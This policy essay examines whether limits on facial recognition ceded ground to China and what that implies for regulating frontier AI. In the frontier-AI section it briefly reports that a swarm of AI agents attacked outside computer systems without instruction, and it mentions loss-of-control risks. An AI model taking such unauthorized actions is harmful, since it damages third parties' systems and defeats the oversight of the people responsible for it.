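This is the best evidence that the technology itself adds to repression, but the data cover 153 projects from 2000 to 2017, so they miss many later safe city deals. Huawei also mostly builds phone and data networks, which let a government intercept messages but have little to do with facial recognition.

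A more recent Institute of Development Studies survey covered 11 African countries. Its researchers told the South China Morning Post that governments had often turned systems sold for public safety against opposition politicians, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists (Nyabiage). The same research found little evidence that the systems reduce overall crime, according to Shinn (2026).

Vendors' crime figures are unreliable. CSIS warned in 2019 that Huawei's sales claims had gone largely unchecked. Huawei had credited its Kenyan system with a 46% fall in crime in 2015 in the areas it covered, but police figures showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. If the cameras do little to reduce crime, the buyers' citizens bear the risk of abuse and get little in return, whoever the vendor is.

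### Uganda, Zambia and Myanmar

The best-known allegations come from a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 14 August 2019. It reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan security officials get into the WhatsApp and Skype accounts of Bobi Wine, a musician and opposition politician. It also reported that they had helped Zambia's government break into the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and that police then tracked and arrested the bloggers. Huawei and both governments denied the allegations, according to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech*. *Huawei rejects spying allegations in Africa* (Tredger, 2019) notes that the Journal found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of or approved the technicians' actions.

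Neither the Uganda case nor the Zambia case involved facial recognition, though people often cite both as proof of what Chinese facial recognition does abroad. The Huawei technicians in Uganda used spyware made by an Israeli company, according to The Herald's *Huawei technicians help governments in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*. If the reports are right, employees of a Chinese vendor helped a repressive government spy on its opponents with a tool from a country allied to the United States, but the reports are not evidence that Beijing ordered the spying.

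Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, similarly separates worries about Chinese systems that rest on documented abuse from those that rest on assumptions. A later documented case, in Uganda, did involve cameras. In November 2020, after deadly protests over another arrest of Wine, the police said they had used their Huawei camera network and face recognition to find suspects.

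A surveillance system can pass from one kind of government to another, as happened in Myanmar. In December 2020, under an elected government, the authorities began running 335 Huawei cameras in the capital, Naypyidaw, that alert them to people on a wanted list. Less than two months later, the army seized power and removed the legal protections against warrantless surveillance. Peterson and Hoffman report that Huawei denies developing the cameras' face and licence-plate recognition.

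The cameras did not cause the coup, but a country's institutions when it signs a contract do not guarantee how it will use the system later, whether the vendor is Huawei or NEC. The finding that mature democracies buy Chinese systems without harm is therefore less reassuring, since the data cover only what has happened to them so far. Those democracies account for a little under half of China's deals.

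Repressive governments have also bought surveillance technology from Western companies. Peterson and Hoffman describe Libya's use of French technology against journalists and Bahrain's probable use of equipment from Trovicor, a German company, to intercept activists' emails and text messages. Oosto, the Israeli face recognition developer formerly called AnyVision, has supplied equipment for checkpoints in the West Bank. Feldstein, testifying to a US congressional commission about Africa, asked whether Chinese exports drive digital repression or only reinforce it. The Western cases suggest that "reinforce" is closer to the truth, because these governments found suppliers outside China.

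### The face recognition standard that failed

A technical standard can help a vendor without any government pressure. If a standard describes how Chinese products already work, Chinese firms can meet it without changing their products, while their rivals must redesign theirs. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) described this as a long-running Chinese strategy. Trade rules strengthen the effect, since members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to base their regulations on international standards. A ministry in a poorer country may also copy a standard into its tender because it has nobody to write its own.

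The main venue was the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). China Telecom made the first of the Chinese proposals in September 2017, according to *F.FRSReqs* (2017), a page from the ITU's archive, although press reports in December 2019 presented the proposals as new. The first proposal came 20 months before San Francisco's vote, so no American ban prompted it.

The draft covered much more than file formats. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) reports that systems should match one image against a library, or every image in one library against every image in another. The draft's examples ranged from identifying police suspects to tracing the movements of people who often appeared in a shopping mall. A leaked version required systems to store features such as race and skin colour, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition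 standards*.

China Telecom wanted the draft to go through a quick approval procedure meant for purely technical matters. According to Wouters in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, the European Commission objected in spring 2020 that the draft had no safeguards for personal data and that nobody could lawfully apply it inside the EU. The United States, Canada and Australia shared its concerns. The agency moved the draft to its slower procedure for standards with policy implications. In December China Telecom tried again at a meeting that one of its employees chaired, and about 25 governments opposed it.

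In April 2021, 19 European countries and the EU formally proposed dropping the draft, according to ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). ITU's project entry, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), shows that the working group agreed to stop work on it that month. A Chinese official, Zhao Houlin, was running the ITU at the time.

Peterson and Hoffman overstated the case in 2022 when they wrote that many countries had adopted China's facial recognition standards from the ITU, because the main proposal never became a standard. But Chinese firms did get less conspicuous texts approved. *Geopolitics of digital standards* counted 33 surveillance projects on the ITU's agenda between 2017 and 2020 that were led by editors from Chinese organizations. By November 2021, the ITU had approved 15, dropped two and was still studying 16. One approved text describes searching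 large amounts of video for a person by face, clothing or build. Another lists face identification as an optional feature.

The meeting that ended work on the face recognition draft also moved three other video surveillance standards towards approval (ITU, 2021). ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018) lists both editors of the failed draft among its editors. The vehicle recognition draft was still under study, at low priority, when ITU began its 2025–2028 programme.

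These numbers probably overstate China's influence. ITU standards are voluntary, and Chinese authorities have paid companies up to a million yuan a year for leading standards work, which rewards the number of proposals as much as their quality. Standardizing an optional feature that most products already have also gives no company much of an advantage. Nobody seems to have shown that a foreign city chose a Chinese vendor because of one of these standards.

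The episode also counts against the race argument. The Commission's central objection was that the draft conflicted with the EU's data protection law, so Europe used its limits at home to stop a Chinese standard abroad. A government with no such rules could still have objected, as the United States did without a national privacy law, but it would have had to argue from principle rather than from its own law.

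### Votes and leverage

A sale gives Beijing leverage only if the buyer needs something that Beijing can withhold, such as software updates, spare parts or the next loan. Beijing must also be willing to withhold it, and the buyer must prefer giving way to finding another supplier. Safe city systems could meet the first condition, because a police force cannot quickly replace a command centre. But there is no well-documented case of China threatening to switch off such a system.

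Access to information may be a more realistic worry. In January 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and paid for, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. Knowing a government's secrets is useful in negotiations, but it is different from being able to change its mind.

Political influence is easiest to look for in United Nations votes. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on Xinjiang, the region where Chinese police have used facial recognition against Uyghurs. Two countries changing sides would have reversed the result. Senegal, one of the 11 African countries in the Institute of Development Studies survey, voted against the debate, as China did. France and Germany, which by Greitens's count had also adopted Chinese policing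 platforms, voted for it.

The contrast probably reflects much more than cameras. Poorer countries vote with China more often than rich ones do, and many of them also depend on Chinese loans and trade. Steinert and Weyrauch (2024), in *Belt and road initiative membership and voting patterns*, studied votes among members of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, through which Beijing seeks to tie countries closer to its political system. But membership can also bring ports, railways and power stations. Isolating the effect of surveillance would require comparing countries with similar Chinese loans and trade, only some of which bought the cameras. No such comparison appears to exist.

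The closest thing to buyers returning a favour concerns the internet rather than cameras. Wouters reports that in December 2020 Burundi, speaking for ten African countries, backed a Chinese proposal at the ITU for a new internet protocol. About 100 Chinese participants attended the meeting. The proposal failed because the group needed consensus and the EU's members, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan refused to support it. The ten governments may have cared more about Huawei's phone networks, a far larger business in Africa, than about anything the company sells to police.

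The Philippines is a counterexample. A Chinese state loan covered nearly all of the cost of the Huawei camera project there, but in 2023, under a new president, the country gave American forces access to four more military bases despite Beijing's objections. One country's choice can't settle the question, but if the loan bought any loyalty, that loyalty did not outlast the change of president.

### If a Western firm had made the sale

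If no Western city or company had restricted facial recognition after 2019, American vendors would have had somewhat more money and perhaps better products. But to win contracts from governments that buy from China during unrest, they would also have needed something useful to police facing a crowd. Chinese firms had developed that through police contracts at home. American firms would have had no comparable customer even without the bans, and creating one would have meant monitoring American protesters on a large scale.

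It is also doubtful that citizens would have been better off with an American system. Beraja and colleagues found that when autocracies and weak democracies bought American surveillance AI during unrest, their elections deteriorated by about as much as when they bought Chinese systems. The American estimate is much less precise, and in both cases it is uncertain whether the purchases caused the deterioration.

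Defenders of the race argument have a stronger point about accountability after an abuse. Western vendors answer to courts, reporters and legislators at home. French judges charged Amesys executives in 2021 over the company's sales to Libya, and in November of that year the United States put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on its Entity List. China has brought no comparable case against Huawei over Uganda or Zambia. This accountability is an advantage for people under surveillance, although in Libya it came ten years too late.

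But those remedies are criminal law and export controls, and a government can use both while keeping its limits on police at home. They also work only if the government is willing to stop a sale. If the US government had let an American firm equip Uganda's police and then cut off support after the arrests of 2020, the police could have switched to Huawei.

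## How the forecasts turned out

The race argument is a forecast, but it rarely includes a date or a measure, so its supporters can treat almost any Chinese success as confirmation. But it implies at least four narrower forecasts that could turn out to be wrong.

| Forecast for the years after the restrictions | Hit | Miss | No test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese vendors' share of sales abroad rises faster than before | Their yearly gains in share grow | Their gains stay the same, shrink or become losses | Nobody measured the share |
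| Contracts that Western vendors give up go to Chinese vendors | Most of those buyers turn to a Chinese firm | Most buy from another Western or allied firm, or buy nothing | No record shows who won |
| Western vendors fall behind in accuracy | Chinese developers take and keep the top places in NIST's one-to-many tests | Western developers hold or regain them | The main developers stop taking part |
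| Countries that restrict the technology lose their say over its rules | Chinese drafts become international rules over their objections | Those countries can still block or shape the rules | Nobody proposes rules they object to |

If a forecast that restraint would cede ground came true, that would not prove restraint was the cause, because Chinese loans or cheap cameras could produce the same result. A failed forecast is stronger evidence against the claim, unless something else, such as the exclusion of Chinese vendors, hid the damage.

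The video surveillance market outside China grew 6.1% in 2023 and 7.5% in 2024, when it reached $16.8 billion, according to *The global video surveillance market shows divergent growth amid technological transformation*, by the market research firm Omdia. Novaira Insights' *Video surveillance market faces faster growth, Chinese reset, and 2026 price shock* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at 7.4%. Hikvision's overseas sales, converted into dollars, grew more slowly each year, by about 4%, 7% and 5%, so its share of that market slipped from roughly 22% to 21%. Both percentages are probably too high, because Hikvision's sales include products such as alarms, but the direction should be right. Its foreign sales grew much faster in 2017 and 2018, so it was almost certainly gaining share then.

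Hikvision's exclusion from the American and Canadian markets explains some of the change, because those markets together grew 9.8% in 2025 and the company could hardly benefit. Its share may have risen in Africa or Latin America even as it fell overall. Even a rough calculation is impossible for safe city systems, because nobody has counted them worldwide since 2022.

The forecast about abandoned contracts can be clearly checked only in the United States, where police forces continued to use French, Japanese, German and American vendors. Abroad, the companies have not said whom they turned away. According to Beraja and colleagues, IBM ruled out sales to certain kinds of regime and Google ruled out sales to all governments, but no public list shows which buyers then went to China.

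The forecast about accuracy looked right in April 2022, when Chinese developers led NIST's one-to-many ranking, but it looked wrong by August 2026.

The clearest evidence on rules is the face recognition standard that China Telecom failed to get through the ITU. India is a newer example of a country influencing what vendors sell. Its video surveillance market shrank by 9.4% in 2025 after it began enforcing certification requirements, according to ICT Business' *Video Surveillance Market Grew 4.3 Percent in 2025*. India did this without banning face searches, and vendors had to comply because its market is big. A country's influence over what vendors sell there seems to depend more on its buying power than on how freely its own police use the technology.

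| Forecast | Verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster gains in share abroad | Miss for cameras, no test for safe city systems | Hikvision's overseas growth slowed and fell below the market's |
| Abandoned contracts go to Chinese vendors | Miss in the United States, no test abroad | American police chose other Western or Japanese software, and nobody has published records of foreign tenders |
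| Western vendors fall behind in accuracy | Miss | Western developers led one-to-many search in 2026 after trailing in 2022 |
| Loss of say over rules | Miss | Western objections stopped the main Chinese standard, though narrower ones passed |

The forecast that foreign rivals would take over the contracts American companies abandoned was wrong in the United States. This was the easiest error to foresee, because a sheriff who lost access to Amazon's service was never likely to turn to SenseTime.

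### Kai-Fu Lee and the Commission

The best-known dated forecast comes from *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who invests in AI start-ups. Lee's category of "perception AI", which lets computers see and hear, includes face recognition (Lee, 2018, *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an extract from the book). He put the balance in perception AI at 60–40 in China's favour and expected it to reach 80–20 in five years, by 2023.

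Lee's reason was close to the race argument. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, he said Americans would be cautious about cameras that affect privacy, while Chinese citizens would more willingly give up some privacy for convenience and security. "I think China will lead there," he said. His forecast was based more on public attitudes than on laws, so it did not depend on any city passing a ban.

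There is no agreed way to test Lee's forecast that China's lead would grow to 80–20, because it is unclear what the figures count. The balance between China and the United States was 53–47 in the export deals that Beraja and colleagues found up to 2021, and 59–41 in client countries. Lee may have been close if he meant installed cameras, since Novaira Insights says China has the largest installed base in the world. He was right that China would lead in the use of the technology, but by his own estimate it was already leading when he made the forecast.

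Reports of the forecast also gave different deadlines. The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018) reported that Lee gave China five years to take the overall lead in AI. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, a Fortune newsletter from the same month, gave the deadline as "within a decade". NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, about a talk on the book, gave it as "as few as two years", apparently for business AI only. The five-year deadline passed in September 2023, and by Lee's own later account that forecast was wrong. In October 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*, he still thought the United States was ahead in research and business AI, though he considered Chinese firms the furthest ahead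 in affordable humanoid robots.

The official American warning came in March 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body that Congress set up. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) quotes its report's forecast that China could surpass the United States in the next decade "if current trends do not change." That forecast can't be proved wrong before 2031, and it may never be tested, because the condition will no longer hold if the United States spends more on AI in the meantime.

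The Commission was relaxed about facial recognition. Its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, told Axios that America may not need to be ahead in mass surveillance, and that he worried more about China's lead in electronic payments. He did criticise another form of restraint, Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China a leader in "some applications" and urged democracies to build privacy protection into AI standards.

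Another commissioner, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, came closer to the race argument. The Debrief reported that he called facial recognition "a great example of the paradox". He said the West had carefully limited surveillance technology but had to prepare for a world in which others did not. Moore described a tension but made no forecast that could be scored.

### Market forecasts against the market

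Research firms' forecasts are easier to check because they include dates and dollar figures. Biometric Update's *Global market for facial recognition devices to surpass $7 billion by 2025* reported Gen Market Insights' August 2018 forecast that the market for face recognition devices would grow from $1.07 billion in 2017 to $7.11 billion in 2025. The firm expected China's share to rise from 29% to almost 45% by 2023, with CloudWalk as the leading vendor. MarketsandMarkets' *Facial Recognition Market Worth $7.0 Billion by 2024* (2019) appeared six weeks after San Francisco's vote. Retail Customer Experience's *Facial recognition to grow 12.5% annually through 2024* (2020) reported Mordor Intelligence's forecast of $9.06 billion by 2024. EMSNow's *IDC Releases China Video Surveillance Equipment Tracker Report* gives a forecast for surveillance equipment in China by the research firm IDC.

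| Forecaster | Market | Starting point | Forecast | Later estimate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gen Market Insights | Face recognition devices | $1.07 billion in 2017 | $7.11 billion in 2025 | None with the same definition | No test |
| MarketsandMarkets | Facial recognition | $3.2 billion in 2019 | $7.0 billion in 2024 | $6.3 billion in 2023, growing about 16% a year | Hit |
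| Mordor Intelligence | Facial recognition | $4.51 billion in 2018 | $9.06 billion in 2024 | $8.58 billion in 2025 | Miss |
| IDC | Surveillance equipment in China | $10.6 billion in 2018 | $20.1 billion in 2023 | About $10 billion in 2023, from Omdia's figures | Miss |

The later estimates for facial recognition come from the firms that made the forecasts, MarketsandMarkets and Mordor Intelligence, so each firm is judging its own forecast. The firms also disagree about the past, since Mordor's figure for 2018 is well above MarketsandMarkets' figure for 2019. Even so, the world market did not collapse after the restrictions. It came close to what one firm expected before the company moratoria and reached about four-fifths of what the other expected.

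Estimates of China's share are much less reliable. Gen Market Insights forecast that China's sales would grow 29.5% a year and the world's 26.8%. At those rates, China's share would reach about 33% by 2023, not the forecast 45%. MarketsandMarkets' *CHINA Facial Recognition Market* values the Chinese market at $502 million in 2023, 8% of the firm's world total. Definitions differ, but a politician could cite a market report for either 8% or 45%.

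IDC's forecasting error matters most for the race argument, because much of the fear of Chinese vendors rested on their huge and growing home market. IDC expected that market to grow 13.6% a year. Omdia estimates that it peaked at about $13 billion in 2021 and then shrank for three years in a row, though Omdia may count fewer products than IDC. Anyone who projected China's lead from its growth in 2018 would have made the same mistake.

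Another IDC forecast is hard to compare with Omdia's figures because IDC was evidently counting more than Omdia does. SecurityBrief Asia reported that IDC expected world sales of surveillance cameras to reach $44 billion by 2025. Omdia's figure for all surveillance equipment in 2024 was $25.9 billion, but IDC had already put the market at around $35 billion in 2021.

### What supporters of restraint expected

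Supporters of restraint usually stated their expectations as hopes. Campaigners for San Francisco's ban wanted other places to follow, and for about two years they did. Judged in 2021, when some twenty cities and counties had joined the list, that hope would have counted as a hit. But Virginia and New Orleans then retreated, and American bans still cover at most about 3% of the population. The EU's limit covers far more people but only one police use, and Italy and Sweden have opted for the exceptions. The fairest verdict is a miss for full bans and a partial hit for narrower limits.

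The hope was that company moratoria would bring a federal law. Amazon said in June 2020 that its one-year pause might give Congress time to act, but Congress did not pass a general law on facial recognition within that year and still has not. Defense One (2021) noted that when the Commission reported in March 2021, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey wanted a moratorium on government use, while the Department of Homeland Security wanted to collect biometric data from all non-citizens passing through ports. The department got the policy it wanted in December 2025.

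Some people also expected the Entity List to cripple Chinese vendors, though that was not its official purpose. They were wrong about the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, which still had more than a third of the world market in 2021, two years after the listing, according to DW's *China's surveillance tech* (2023). SenseTime and Megvii suffered more, though both were already losing money. Schmidt told Axios that hardware exports are much easier to control than algorithms, which may partly explain why Hikvision and Dahua kept so much of the market, since they could write their own recognition software.

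### Warnings that may have worked

Some of the race argument's failed forecasts are only weak evidence against it, because the restraint was too small to test it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument is right and heavy restraint would make a country lose its lead. The country then adopts heavy restraint and keeps its lead. If the chance of that was 20% if the argument is right and 90% if it is wrong, belief in the argument should fall from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. Now suppose the country's bans remove only 3% of demand. It would probably keep its lead either way, with chances of perhaps 85% and 90%, so belief should fall only to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.9), or 49%. American bans on facial recognition are much closer to the 3% case.

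Defenders of the race argument can also argue that their warnings kept the restraint small. IBIA, for example, warned of lost leadership, and Congress never voted on a moratorium. If the warning persuaded people to limit the restraint, that would explain why the predicted loss did not happen.

That defence needs evidence that legislators held back because of foreign competition. The evidence suggests that they did so mostly because of rising crime and lobbying on other grounds, such as public safety. Opponents of face searches could similarly say that police would be scanning every American crowd if campaigners had not raised the alarm. Their evidence is slightly better, since Chicago and Detroit bought live systems and then left them off for fear of public opposition.

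Another problem is that anyone who writes tests of the forecasts in 2026 already knows the results and can pick a measure that supports their view. A count of countries that have ever bought a Chinese system favours the race argument, because the count can never fall. Accuracy rankings now favour the argument's critics, but would not have in 2022.

### A claim that could fail

When Zuckerberg told senators that American firms could "fall behind Chinese competitors", he did not say in what, by when or after how much regulation. A version that somebody could check might read:

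> If, at the end of 2027, laws stop the police from buying facial recognition in places with at least a fifth of the US population, there is a 70% chance that Chinese vendors' combined share of video surveillance revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa will rise by at least five percentage points between 2027 and 2031, and by more than it rose between 2023 and 2027.

Omdia already sells this measure in a yearly database of the largest vendors' market shares by region. Leaving out the Americas removes the market where excluding Chinese firms distorts the figures most, though British and other European limits on Chinese cameras would still have some effect. A threshold of five points is demanding, given that Hikvision's share recently fell by about one point. The database covers cameras and other equipment as well as facial recognition, so it measures surveillance vendors' overall strength.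 If Chinese firms did gain five points, a researcher would still have to compare American vendors with Japanese ones before attributing the gain to American law.

Both sides can be scored because the forecast includes a probability. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it fails, so lower scores are better. Somebody who says 70% scores 0.09 if the forecast comes true and 0.49 if it fails. A critic who says 10% scores 0.81 or 0.01, respectively. The forecast is void if the bans never reach a fifth of the population, which is the most likely outcome, since they cover at most 3% today.

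## The same argument about frontier AI

American bans on face searches covered too few people to test the race argument properly. A law that slowed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would be a much harder test because it would bind the leading developers. Industry's position is also different. In 2020, trade groups for face recognition vendors lobbied against a moratorium. In 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies asked for limits on their own work, and some of the loudest opposition came from people close to the White House.

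### Who uses it, and against what

The Trump administration adopted the race argument as policy in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The plan directs agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related money. It also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past orders, which include the one that made Paravision's predecessor delete its users' photographs.

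The plan opposed domestic restraint but accepted some limits. It called for stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, which limit what American firms may sell to China, and left states free to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

In Congress, the argument has mainly been used against state AI laws. In June 2025 senators tied a ten-year freeze on enforcing those laws to $500 million of broadband money, CIO Dive reported. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, warned technology leaders at the time that China was "not years behind us" but "maybe" three to six months. The White House later clarified that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. A few weeks after his warning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

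The president then signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but states kept passing them. In June 2026, House members from both parties proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Democrats won both chambers that November. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavy regulation but to need a bill that can survive a presidential veto.

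People who agree that AI matters for national security draw opposite conclusions about government control of it. Brian Babin, a Republican congressman from Texas, wrote in July that the race with China "hinges on smart policy, not government control" (Babin (2026), in *Trump sees the China threat*). Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, share that concern but want Congress, rather than the states, to take control of the technology quickly.

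Sacks has used the argument most persistently. In January 2026 he warned that "pessimism" could lose the United States the AI race (Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). On 8 June, after leaving his White House post, he warned that an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration could lose the country the race because, he said, it was only six to nine months ahead (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Yet Fox's *David Sacks warns overregulation could cost US the AI race to China* describes him explaining the administration's own 30-day review period for advanced models in the same conversation. He evidently thought a month's delay was acceptable, so his disagreement with the AI companies is partly over how much delay is too much.

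### What the companies asked for

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, including that of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August.

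Amodei did ask for a slower pace, on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sacks replied that they did not need Washington's permission to slow down, a response that *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported approvingly.

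This is a fair challenge, and the companies give the same answer Microsoft's Brad Smith gave about facial recognition in 2018. They say any company that slows down alone loses business to the others, so each waits for a rule that binds them all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem in its headline.

Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, summarize its terms:

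- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model from the start of training or internal use, before any release.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as bank supervisors do.
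- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.
- An agency would hold back models that pass set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait and put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate today's AI from the dangerous kind. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's that proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but according to Parekh they named no enforcer or waiting period.

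Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". As VandeHei and Allen quote him, he objects to fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. This argument is about competition among American companies, and it has some force, since a $10 million test is trivial for Anthropic but would ruin a start-up. But the rules are meant for frontier models, so the burden on small firms depends on which models Congress decides to cover.

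Amodei himself uses the race argument against going as far as a general pause, which he rejects partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants the United States to hold the line on export controls, and he backs three bills on chips to keep the American lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his reply to people who cite China as an objection to his plan: Washington has other ways to slow China down, and the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. In his view, then, how cautious the United States can be depends on how close China is.

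### Whether the argument changes minds

Politicians presumably repeat the race argument because they think it lowers support for regulation. A researcher could test whether it does by showing one group a warning about China and another group a neutral text, then asking both about the same bill.

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) comes close to testing this argument. In a survey of 2,000 American adults, some respondents read an argument for staying ahead of China, others read about the dangers of an arms race or humanity's common interests, and the rest read no argument. All of them then rated two statements, that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work to cooperate with China. Those who had read the argument for staying ahead agreed with both statements about equally. Only those who had read about the dangers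 of an arms race agreed clearly more with cooperation. The survey had no question about regulation and took place in 2018, before most respondents had used a chatbot, so the result is only suggestive.

A 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, supports the same conclusion. About 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, though nearly as many thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most people apparently do not think they have to choose between the two aims. The argument about rivals may matter more to legislators, who hear it from lobbyists, than to voters.

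### Is there a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, is the best-known sceptic. In a 2018 paper, he and Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, running one and somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone can encourage people to cut corners on safety and treat foreign colleagues as enemies. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence that China's leaders were racing to build an all-powerful AI, and that the story suited American companies that wanted money and light regulation.

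Chinese policy gives him some support. In August 2025 the government set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. The target is about spreading AI through the economy, which a country could do without having the best model.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He finds a contradiction in Amodei's position, because if AI becomes powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, the country that builds it might not be able to control it.

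There is a case that the US and China are in a race even without proof of a secret Chinese project. American and Chinese developers compete for the same users and release comparable models within months of each other. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner described the Chinese company Moonshot AI as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Zimmermann 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*). China's government said in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow, so a side that fears the other might get ahead has reason to hurry even if it would rather not.

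The sceptics and the believers differ most over that last point. If progress stays gradual, the contest resembles ordinary commercial rivalry and coming second is tolerable, but if it compounds, being a few months behind at the wrong moment could matter a great deal. Amodei believes progress started to speed up sharply in the summer of 2026. Events since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote have therefore strengthened the case for worrying about a race, although they provide little evidence about whether Beijing wants one.

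### Where facial recognition is a poor guide

Bans on police use could affect vendors' research only indirectly, through lost sales, while a law that lets the government stop a training run would affect it directly. The finding that bans cost vendors little therefore does not apply to Amodei's plan, and this difference favours the race argument. The limit on federal funding for stem-cell research is a better precedent, and American output in that field fell quickly at first.

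But many AI laws do resemble the facial recognition bans. A state that tells employers how they may use AI to screen job applicants, or bans a kind of fake video, restricts a few uses of AI without limiting what developers can build. The evidence from facial recognition applies well to such laws, and it suggests they reduce national competitiveness only slightly. Politicians have mostly used the race argument against state laws, many of which are of this kind. The argument would be stronger against the November plan, but Sacks, at least as quoted, did not use it there.

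Frontier AI also depends on scarce hardware. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, most of which American firms design and a Taiwanese firm makes. By contrast, even a little-known company can write a leading face recognition algorithm, and the Entity List could not stop Hikvision from writing its own. A government that can restrict advanced chips can slow a rival while it slows its own companies, an option nobody had with facial recognition. As long as the chip controls work, restraint on frontier AI should therefore cede less ground than the facial recognition record suggests. But copying a finished model costs much less than training one, and chip controls do less to prevent it.

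The customers also differ. Police chiefs and mayors bought safe city systems for reasons such as a Chinese loan, and kept them for years. Frontier models have users all over the world, many of them programmers who can switch to another model in an afternoon. An American company that fell a few months behind could lose these users far faster than it would lose a police force, which strengthens the race argument. But it could also win them back far faster, because nobody has to replace any cameras, and this weakens the argument. Loans matter less for frontier models, so the evidence that foreign buyers chose safe city systems for reasons unrelated to quality is of little use here.

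In facial recognition, the lead in accuracy changed hands without much consequence. The same may not be true of AI that can improve itself, because the leader's advantage might grow until followers cannot catch up. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it again favours the race argument. It is also the least certain, since followers in AI have so far stayed within months of the leaders.

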